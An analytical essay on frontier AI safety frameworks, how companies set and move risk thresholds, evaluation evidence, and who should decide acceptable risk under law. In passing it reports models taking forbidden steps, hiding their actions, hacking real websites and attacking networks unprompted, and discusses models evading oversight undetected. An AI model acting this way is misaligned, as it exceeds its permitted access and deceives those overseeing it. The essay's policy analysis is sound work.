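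The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". The company sets an alert threshold for its tests below each level as a safety margin, so that it has time to respond before a model gets there. If a model reaches a critical level, the company must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before public release.

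In both frameworks, a company that finds a dangerous ability may still release the model, but it must show that its protections are good enough. The frameworks set this acceptance threshold with the words "sufficiently" and "adequate", and neither gives a number. The two companies have written far more about how to recognise a dangerous ability than about how much risk may remain with the protections in place.

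### What follows from an inconclusive test?

Anthropic's earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had a more definite rule, which was that each capability threshold required a set of safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon, the company had to apply a set called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). These safeguards included filters to block dangerous answers and stronger security to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights.

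The policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had already passed the threshold. Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might have to do this for a long time with models that nobody had shown to be close to the threshold.

The choice of default can reverse a decision. Suppose two companies each start with a 50% probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and both run the test described earlier, which detects the ability in only eight runs out of twenty. Neither company detects the ability, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 and both correctly lower the probability to about 38%. One company adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure that a model is dangerous, so it adds none. The other omits safeguards only when it is 95% sure that a model is not dangerous, so it adds them.

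If they had used the better test, which detects the ability in nineteen runs out of twenty, a clean result would have lowered the probability to just under 5%. Neither company would then have added safeguards, so the default matters most when the evidence is weak.

A company that waits for 95% certainty of danger before adding safeguards is acting as if needless safeguards were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. A company that demands 95% certainty of safety before going without them is acting as if the reverse were true. Few people would defend the first company's weighting for biological weapons, but a company adopts something like it, perhaps without noticing, whenever it writes "we found no evidence of danger" and goes ahead.

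The default also affects a company's incentive to test well. If safeguards are required only once someone proves danger, a company can avoid them by running weak tests, which seldom prove anything. Weak tests won't free it from the safeguards if it has to prove safety first. It may still be tempted to run tests biased in its favour, but it gains nothing from tests that are merely uninformative.

Anthropic applied its default in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. In its announcement of version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described the evidence as being in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models by then passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but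 the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out before the trial ended.

Anthropic put the safeguards in place although it had not found that its model could help terrorists. It acted as if the claim were true without accepting it, much as rescuers dig for survivors they don't expect to find. This protected the public while the trial went on. But it did little to persuade anyone else, and Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty was a weak argument for action by governments or other companies.

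Anthropic had also changed what the safeguards had to achieve. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, shortly before the release, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop employees with access to the systems that run the weights. Anthropic argued that weapons novices were more likely to get an unguarded model by bypassing the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal one anyway. That may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

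### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Another threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A company whose models can do that might lose track of how they are changing its research. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security and write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims.

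For a while Anthropic could easily rule this ability out by testing models on a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't complete such tasks can't do a researcher's whole job. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, models did so well on most of these tests that a high score no longer showed how far a model was from the threshold. In a note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like".

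METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the main evidence, a survey of 16 staff members. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from the company that one of them had never directly answered the question.

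METR's most important objection is that the answer options were so coarse that the survey would have given the same result whether the fifteen other respondents all privately thought the chance was 1% or 40%. METR recommends adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage. It also doubts that staff can make such estimates accurately, because its earlier experiments with software developers showed that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their work.

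Contacting only the people with worrying answers introduces a bias, though perhaps a small one. Suppose that in a survey of 100 people, 20 believe a model meets the threshold and 80 don't, and a tenth of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Then 26 people say yes, but only 18 of them mean it. If the company follows up only with those 26, it corrects the eight false alarms but misses the two people who said no by mistake. The final count is 18 instead of 20. METR classed this as a minor issue and saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It also thought the survey's wording might influence people's answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

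A further objection is that even if the survey showed that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace researchers, it wouldn't rule out the danger. A model that ran all their experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI development dramatically.

METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. Reporting only that METR agreed would therefore have hidden that it rejected Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to leave out the veto.

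When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on subjective judgments about the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle a close call, because writing the report was a small burden compared with the danger, and worth it even if the model had probably not crossed the threshold.

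### The price of admitting that a model is dangerous

It is much harder for a company to be this relaxed about a threshold when crossing it has severe consequences. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not find adequate safeguards for a model that needed them, it would have to withdraw the model, and in some cases pause training or delete the weights. The next thresholds were likely to require security against the spies of hostile governments. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the highest level of such security is "currently not possible".

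Suppose that ignoring a real danger would be 50 times as bad as running needless filters, and that a needless pause in development would be 25 times as bad as needless filters. Suppose also that either precaution would prevent the harm. Filters are then justified if the odds of danger are above 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%, while a pause is justified only if the odds are above 1 to 2, a probability of one third. A company that thinks the probability is 20% should install filters but not pause.

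If the company's policy calls for a pause whenever it cannot rule the danger out, a 20% probability of danger requires a pause even if the company believes pausing is wrong. The company can then pause anyway, openly break the policy, or persuade itself that the probability is really 2%. It can persuade itself without anyone lying, because evaluators can always find a reason to discount a test or trust a reassuring survey.

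Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list this temptation among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt great pressure to conclude that its models lacked the abilities in question.

In version 3, Anthropic separated the description of a risk from the response to it. A Risk Report is supposed to state how large the risk is, and no finding automatically triggers a pause. The demanding safeguards for future models are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't. A separate "Frontier Safety Roadmap" lists goals the company thinks it can reach, and the company publicly grades its own progress.

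Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but later viewed it more favourably. They had always doubted that the company would pause, and the old policy included an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar protections. They think admitting such limits is better than retaining a promise that nobody will carry out. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company was seriously worried, whereas a report in which it admits a high risk but defends the release will attract less attention.

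The rewriting therefore protected the rule of confirmation by weakening the rule of acceptance. Anthropic has less reason to understate a risk because stating it has so few consequences. Judging by the numbers above, another remedy could be to require increasingly burdensome precautions as the probability of danger rises. A company that thought the danger 20% likely could then say so, install its filters, and pause only if the evidence became stronger.

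### Moving the threshold

Companies that separate findings from consequences still have some reason to stay below a threshold. Anthropic announced that it was getting hard to show that a model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, and two weeks later it replaced that threshold in version 3 of its policy. The new threshold required AI to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic has since revised it twice. In version 3.4, progress has to be twice as fast as both the pace without AI's contribution and the fastest extended pace before it. If normal progress multiplies a model's effective resources by nine in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying them by about 81. A model that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

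In the latest revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which is a fair reading of its purpose. But a company in this position would be relying on its models for a great deal of its research without meeting the threshold.

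Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold previously covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models may significantly help such groups but don't meet the new threshold.

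The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects that if a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, the company will rewrite or ignore the threshold, and that if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing one, the company will act as if it had. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they need much stronger reasons than they have had, especially when a decision is pending. He also thinks they should be willing to accept some disadvantage to keep a rule that now looks silly.

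"Significantly help" was vague, and Anthropic may have improved the threshold by making it more exact. But a company might make the same revision either because it has learned something about weapons or because it wants to avoid a consequence. Anthropic helped its readers by disclosing where its models stood under both wordings. A company could do this whenever it changes a threshold, and could apply the stricter wording to any model it had already tested by then.

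### A restriction that no threshold required

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far higher than its predecessors on many benchmarks. Because the model was so good at hacking, the company didn't put it on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

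No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy required this. Version 2.2 had listed cyberattacks only as an ability to keep under review, and Williams and Freund report that version 3 dropped the references to them. The company's estimate of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes, did not seem to require it either. Anthropic rated that risk very low, although higher than for earlier models, after seeing the model take forbidden steps to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had also tried to hide what they were doing.

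Defenders of discretion can point to this case, because a company that did only what its policy required could have sold the model to everyone. A few days earlier, in version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic had made it clearer that it could pause development or release whenever it saw fit. But outsiders could not have predicted the restriction from the policy, and they still cannot use it to predict how Anthropic will treat the next model with similar skills.

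The restriction also had a flaw. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at outside firms exploited it to get access to models they weren't supposed to use. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it. A committee that approves a limited release on the grounds that only vetted customers will have the model is also accepting the claim that nobody else can get access, and that claim needs separate evidence.

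### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its second full Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, including some in which AI agents had broken out of tests. Yet the company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating.

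Those arguments have a mathematical form. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

and it argues that at least one factor is small in every case. Much depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at escaping oversight without leaving traces. Finding no sign of a hidden aim is good evidence that there isn't one only if the model couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic admits that if this claim is false, many of the others fail with it.

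An argument like this can justify a low estimate while leaving some doubt about the argument itself. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't, and that Anthropic is 95% sure it is sound. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700, nearly six times the figure that the argument supports. If the company then watches other developers' safety arguments fail and becomes only 90% sure of its own, the risk rises to about 1 in 900. Nobody has found a mistake in the argument, but the estimate should go up all the same.

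The incidents were evidence about how far to trust arguments of this kind, although The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. One of Anthropic's own mishaps is further evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. In three cases it hacked real websites, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. A developer that has missed this should be less sure that it would notice a model misbehaving. Thezvi thinks "low" is the right rating, and would have wanted it even if nearly all of Anthropic's claims had convinced him.

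Anthropic published the higher rating and stated that its arguments supported the lower one, so readers could see how much it had added for doubt. This helps decision makers avoid adding the same caution again. Anthropic had also asked one of its own models to review the draft, and it published the model's comments, which show that senior staff had argued on both sides of the change.

The new rating had no obvious effect on what the company did. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release a stronger internal model, called Model 2, but isn't slowing development broadly. The policy attaches no consequence to either "low" or "very low", so readers could tell that the company's belief had changed but not what difference the change should make.

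The August report also corrected the February one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access without these filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, so nobody could notice the problem in the usual records.

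Anthropic searched the raw transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the risk in February had been "low", not "very low" as it had reported at the time.

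That correction is right because the mistake created a risk, even though it seems to have caused no harm. However many attacks the filters withstood in testing, the results were no evidence of safety on a platform where the filters weren't running. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of the same sort that it didn't know about.

### A "Critical" rating and a release

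OpenAI's framework allowed the company to sell GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two days after rating it Critical for hacking, because the framework requires safeguards for models rated Critical rather than banning them.

To justify the release, OpenAI had to accept a further hypothesis, that the remaining risk was low enough with the safeguards in place. When Astra later broke into AISI's simulated company network, the safeguards were off, so the result strengthened the case for the rating but didn't change the case for the release. Evidence about safeguards is harder to get because it has to cover tricks that attackers haven't invented yet.

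The safeguards also have to deal with two separate dangers. Filters on customers' requests may stop criminals from using Astra to attack a bank, but they won't necessarily stop Astra from attacking somebody on its own initiative, as it did in more than a quarter of the AISI simulations described earlier. OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use of tools is more relevant to the second danger, if it can detect and stop an attack in time.

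OpenAI's willingness to rate its own product, Astra, Critical fits the earlier point about incentives, because the company could meet the requirements that came with the rating. Astra went on sale two days after getting the highest danger rating, which a sceptic would take as a sign that those requirements are too light. Whether they are depends on how good the safeguards are, which the rating doesn't measure. A reader who knew only the companies' thresholds would have guessed wrong about both Astra, which OpenAI sold after it crossed one, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted for its hacking skills despite having no threshold for them.

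### Why the wording stays vague

An assessment published in December 2025 scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. It gave one developer no points for stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

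Much of the problem was discretionary wording. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and often didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto. They promised to develop protections without specifying them. Several measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. The assessors accepted that such wording might be practical given the uncertainty, but pointed out that it limits what outsiders can check before something goes wrong.

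Companies have reasons for keeping their options open, and Anthropic has explained its own. Its first policy required tests every three months, which pushed staff to test often when they could have been improving the tests. It once finished a round of evaluations three days late because a team was getting better at drawing out what the model could do. The delay technically violated the policy but made the results more reliable. The company also found that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or exaggerate old ones, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

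Anthropic had similar trouble with its safety margin. Its first policy required evaluators to leave room for a sixfold increase in the computing power behind a model, but they had no technique that could predict a model's abilities that precisely. Anthropic later stopped listing exact safeguards for future models because it found the lists too rigid. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

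These are good reasons to be flexible about how to gather and interpret evidence, but much weaker reasons to be flexible about how much risk to accept. A company can change its tests every month and still commit to adding safeguards unless it is 95% sure that a model can't help a novice build a weapon. A better test will let the company reach 95% more easily or learn sooner that it can't.

Competition is the one reason that bears on how much risk to accept, and Anthropic relies on it openly. A company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But this justifies an exception for a particular situation, which a company can describe in advance, as Anthropic has tried to do, and not a promise that it "may consider pausing", which it can keep without ever pausing.

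## Who should set the acceptance threshold?

A company that promises only to "consider pausing" still decides how much risk to accept. It usually also runs most of the tests, so it both supplies the evidence and decides how much is enough. In most other dangerous industries, a public authority sets the limit and the company has to show that its product stays within it.

Hempel's distinction allows one careful person to apply a rule of confirmation and then a rule of acceptance. Whether to give the two jobs to different people depends on how far we can trust one person to do both, and on who has the right to choose values that other people must live with.

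### Assessing a risk and managing it

In the 1970s American agencies began to regulate many chemicals that might cause cancer, often on thin evidence. Their decisions about saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde caused bitter disputes, and Congress asked for a study of whether the scientists who estimate such risks should work apart from the officials who regulate the chemicals. The resulting National Research Council report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), defined risk assessment as the use of facts to determine how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management is the choice of what to do about the hazard, which also depends on engineering, economics and politics.

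A risk assessment has up to four steps. Scientists ask whether a chemical causes a certain harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the chemical people are exposed to. They then describe the resulting risk and its uncertainty. They can complete all four steps without saying whether the risk is acceptable.

The committee wanted agencies to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities, but it advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation. It thought the main problem was missing data, which a new organisation would not supply. A separate body would also respond more slowly to regulators' needs and make it harder for assessors and regulators to talk to each other. The committee compared arrangements at four agencies and found that none had a clear advantage.

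The committee also thought that risk assessment involved policy. Assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence, for example by choosing a mathematical model to estimate the effect of low doses from experiments with high ones. The committee had therefore allowed for much of what Douglas argued 17 years later about value judgments that enter before anyone weighs the evidence. Its remedy was a set of "inference guidelines", written defaults for filling such gaps. An agency would decide once, in public, whether to assume that poisons have a safe dose, and would depart from that default only when evidence about a particular chemical justified it.

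In *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, a chapter of a 1996 National Academies report, another committee of the Council accepted that the distinction helps to protect science from political pressure and to keep the size of a risk separate from the cost of reducing it. But the committee thought that too strict a separation had led agencies to treat the description of a risk as a summary that experts write at the end. It wanted agencies to consult the people who would make or live with a decision before choosing what to study, so that they would get "the right science" as well as get the science right.

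The committee attributed the change partly to a shift in agencies' work. Before the 1970s, Congress usually decided which findings would lead to regulation, so an agency mainly had to establish facts such as whether a chemical caused cancer. Agencies later faced vaguer problems, for which no law specified the relevant harms or the right response. AI evaluators mostly face this second kind of problem. The National Research Council's *Science and decisions* (2009) placed the 1983 scheme within a broader framework for decisions about risk.

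### Whose values define a tolerable risk?

International standards make a similar division. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies, defines risk analysis as using available information to identify hazards and estimate risk. Risk evaluation then determines whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level. The guide defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

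The guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, so analysis alone can't establish that a product is safe. It also advises writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word as a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. An evaluator could similarly replace "the model is safe" with "we found no harmful answers to these 520 requests".

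The two traditions define "risk assessment" differently, which can mislead readers of company reports. ISO/IEC includes both analysis and evaluation in the term, whereas the American committee left out acceptability. A company that publishes a "risk assessment" may therefore be offering only an estimate of the risk, or may also be saying that the risk is acceptable.

Standards also differ about whose values count. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which is identical to an ISO vocabulary, has each organisation judge the risks it faces against criteria based on its own objectives and circumstances, though the organisation may take these criteria from laws or standards. That makes sense when a firm is risking its own money, but an AI company that judges bioweapons risks this way is applying its own objectives to risks that fall mostly on people outside the company.

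### Regulators that set the limit

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It can't argue that its aircraft is useful enough to justify a limit of one in a million.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found the same general pattern in nuclear power, food and medicines. Government agencies define the acceptable risk, companies must demonstrate that they meet it, and inspectors check. The American nuclear regulator, for example, requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year and the chance of a large release of radioactive material is below 1 in a million.

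A public authority can also keep the decision without relying mainly on numbers. In Britain, a nuclear operator writes a safety case to show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and the regulator judges each plant separately. This approach may suit AI because its total risks are hard to estimate, but it demands more of the regulator, who must understand the company's argument well enough to reject it.

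### Arguments for separation

The public has a claim to decide how much risk it bears. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) call it "chilling" that Google alone decides how to define a dangerous capability threshold, whether its model has crossed it, and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set these thresholds. An elected government, which voters can remove, has a better claim than a company's executives to decide what risks other people should run.

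However, governments often act late and have interests of their own. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. A government that wants to beat a rival country at AI might also tolerate more risk than a cautious company would. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although no law required it to. These are reasons to let companies be stricter than the public limit, as airlines can be, but not to let them be laxer.

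The second argument is that companies have a conflict of interest, because a company gains from releasing its model and bears only part of the harm if the model is dangerous. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they see less and less reason to treat AI as an exception.

An outside limit doesn't remove a company's conflict of interest, because a company that can't change the threshold can still produce a reassuring estimate. For example, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly if a new flight-control system activated by mistake. It therefore classified such a malfunction as less than catastrophic, so the regulator's strictest limit did not apply. Two crashes killed 346 people. When outsiders set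 the threshold, outsiders also need to check the evidence.

Separation also makes evidence useful to more people. Jeffrey wanted his laboratory to report a probability so that the physician and the vet could each apply their own standard. Similarly, an AI company, a regulator, a hospital and an insurer could all use a report that gives the number of harmful answers, the number of trials and the test's detection rate. If the report gives only the verdict "acceptable", each of them has to trust the evaluator's values. Douglas's reply is that a report may seem equally useful to all four readers even when the evaluator has already made choices that favour one of them.

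### Arguments against separation

Evaluators who work alone may not answer the questions that decision-makers need answered. Maine's board, for example, had put off its dioxin limit to wait for a federal reassessment. EPA completed a 2,000-page reassessment in 1994, at a cost of $6 million. According to the National Academies, it did not resolve the dispute about dioxin and cancer, and it would have been of limited use even if it had. Officials deciding where to put a waste incinerator also had to consider other chemicals, other diseases, and whether the neighbourhood already had too much pollution.

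The US government spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive waste would leak from a proposed permanent store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Regulators considered that surface storage would be acceptably safe for decades, so many opponents wanted to know whether anyone needed a permanent store yet. More precise estimates of leakage could not settle that question.

An AI evaluator can make the same mistake. Suppose a release committee has to choose between selling a model to everyone with filters and selling it to vetted customers without them. If the evaluators test the unfiltered model on requests from imaginary novices, they have studied neither option. The release committee can prevent this by telling the evaluators which options it is considering before they design the test. It doesn't need to influence the grading or see early results. The 1996 National Academies committee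 wanted this kind of consultation, but the *Principles for Risk Characterization* in its report also require protecting the analysis from political and other pressures that might bias its results.

A more troubling objection is that separation makes the evaluator's choices look like neutral science. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, another chapter of the 1996 report, gives the example of the Mediterranean fruit fly in California. Officials assumed the flies had recently arrived on infested fruit, so that spraying pesticide could eradicate them, and studied how dangerous the spray would be to residents. Critics believed the flies were already breeding in the state and that spraying could not get rid of them. They also said the state had an interest in assuming otherwise, since a quick eradication would reassure buyers of Californian fruit. If the critics were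 right, even a perfect study of the spray would have compared the wrong options.

The chapter also describes Chester, a poor industrial city in Pennsylvania that already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and other hazardous sites. When a company proposed a plant to clean contaminated soil, the state planned to study only the extra risk from the new plant, but residents wanted to know the total risk from all the sites. Their objection also applies to AI companies that measure only marginal risk. An evaluator who reports only marginal risk has chosen the comparison that makes a release easiest to defend, even if her calculations are correct.

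Defenders of separation can reply that merging the jobs would hide these choices even more. If the officials who wanted to spray had also estimated its dangers, their assumptions would have been no easier to see. The 1983 committee proposed that assessors explain their choice of assumptions in written reports and that independent scientists review those reports. This helps with assumptions that the assessors know they are making, but it helps less with options that nobody involved thought of, which is why the 1996 committee wanted to involve affected people from the start.

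Evaluators also know the weak points of their tests better than anyone who reads the results. An evaluator may remember that the tools kept crashing, or that a colleague was close to a breakthrough when time ran out. A committee that reads "no dangerous ability found" could put the probability of danger at 5%, while an evaluator who knows how poor the test was puts it at 38%.

This is a good reason for the committee to listen to her, but not for her to make its decision. She knows how weak the evidence is, and she can report that without saying how much risk other people should accept. Some of what she knows will be hard to put in writing, so the committee should question her in person. The objections to separation therefore count against isolating evaluators from decision makers, which even the 1983 committee opposed. They don't show that a company should have the final say over its own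 limit.

### Who decides under AI law

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice write their own acceptance criteria. For each serious risk, they normally define tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company may express its estimate of the risk as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". It must explain in a report on the model why it went ahead. A company can therefore comply by comparing an estimate of "moderate" with a limit it chose itself, provided its reasons satisfy the regulator.

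The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand safeguards when its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. It can also restrict or recall a model where it considers this necessary. So a company sets the first acceptance threshold, and the Commission can overrule it by applying its own, which nobody has stated in numbers. This is better than leaving the company unchecked, but the company can't be sure in advance how much risk the Commission will tolerate.

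California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, and it must follow that framework. The law defines a catastrophe as certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, but it leaves developers to decide how likely such an incident must be before they hold back a model.

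The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. This makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer says it will withhold any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, then releases one it rates at 1 in 5,000. That developer has broken the law, but a rival that set its limit at 1 in 100 could release a model fifty times as dangerous without violating its own framework.

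New York's legislature tried a stricter approach. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, so judges rather than developers would have shaped the acceptance rule case by case. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies instead on published frameworks, prompt reports of serious incidents, and a new state office to oversee developers.

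### When the government has to prove the danger

A law can also set an acceptance threshold by deciding who has to prove what. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording about state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

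This rule contains two thresholds. One is how large a risk has to be to count as catastrophic, and the other is how sure the court must be that the risk is that large. Suppose a 1 in 100 chance of disaster is enough, and the court applies the usual civil standard, under which the government must show that its claim is more likely true than not. After hearing the experts, the judge thinks there is a 40% probability that the chance of disaster is 1 in 20, and a 60% probability that it is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is

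0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.02

or 1 in 50, which is twice the limit. The government still loses, because the judge thinks it only 40% likely that the risk is above 1 in 100. If the company instead had to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100, it would lose on the same evidence.

The word "imminent" adds a further hurdle, because a model that could help someone develop a weapon over two years might be very dangerous without being an imminent danger. The government would also have to prove its case largely with evidence that the company holds, so weak tests would help the company.

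A serious argument for making the government go to court is that officials who could block a model on mere suspicion might use that power to punish a company they disliked or protect one they favoured. A judge would make them produce reasons. But a company could also challenge a licence refusal in court, so judicial review doesn't require the government to bear the burden of proof from the start. Drug companies, for example, must show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it, and they can still contest the regulator's decision.

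The arrangements differ most in who can set the limit and who can stop a release:

| | Who sets the limit | Who supplies most of the evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | The regulator | The manufacturer | The manufacturer or the regulator |
| EU code and AI Act | The company, subject to the Commission | The company, though the Commission can run its own evaluation | The company or the Commission |
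| California's SB 53 | The company | The company | Mainly the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The company | The company | Mainly the company |
| The October 2026 bill | Congress in general terms, and a court in each case | The company and its evaluators | The company, or a court if the government proves its case |

### What public evaluators conclude

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but does not decide whether companies may release them. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any AI system "safe". AISI's reports mostly follow that plan. After GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its simulated company network, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both.

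That conclusion is about whether the models had reached a threshold that OpenAI wrote. AISI did not say that the threshold was in the right place, or that OpenAI's safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. A reader could agree with every finding and still think that OpenAI should have withheld both models. AISI's restraint makes its reports useful to governments and companies that would set a different threshold, although AISI still has to make value judgments about which dangers to test for and how hard to test for them.

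Newman and colleagues want public institutes to help set thresholds as well as run tests. This would bring in people who don't profit from a release. But staff who did both jobs might be tempted to interpret a test in a way that defended a limit they had written. Setting thresholds could also reduce an institute's access to models. AISI depends largely on voluntary sharing by companies, which might share less with testers who could stop a sale. The Commission has the legal power to evaluate models, so it depends less on companies' goodwill.

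### Workable divisions of labour

The simplest improvement is to fix the threshold before anyone knows the result. A company could publish the highest risk it will accept, the tests that will count, and what it will do after each outcome. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing each of four independent tests. If the company can choose afterwards which test counts, the chance that it will have a pass to point to is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Naming the test in advance keeps that chance at 5%.

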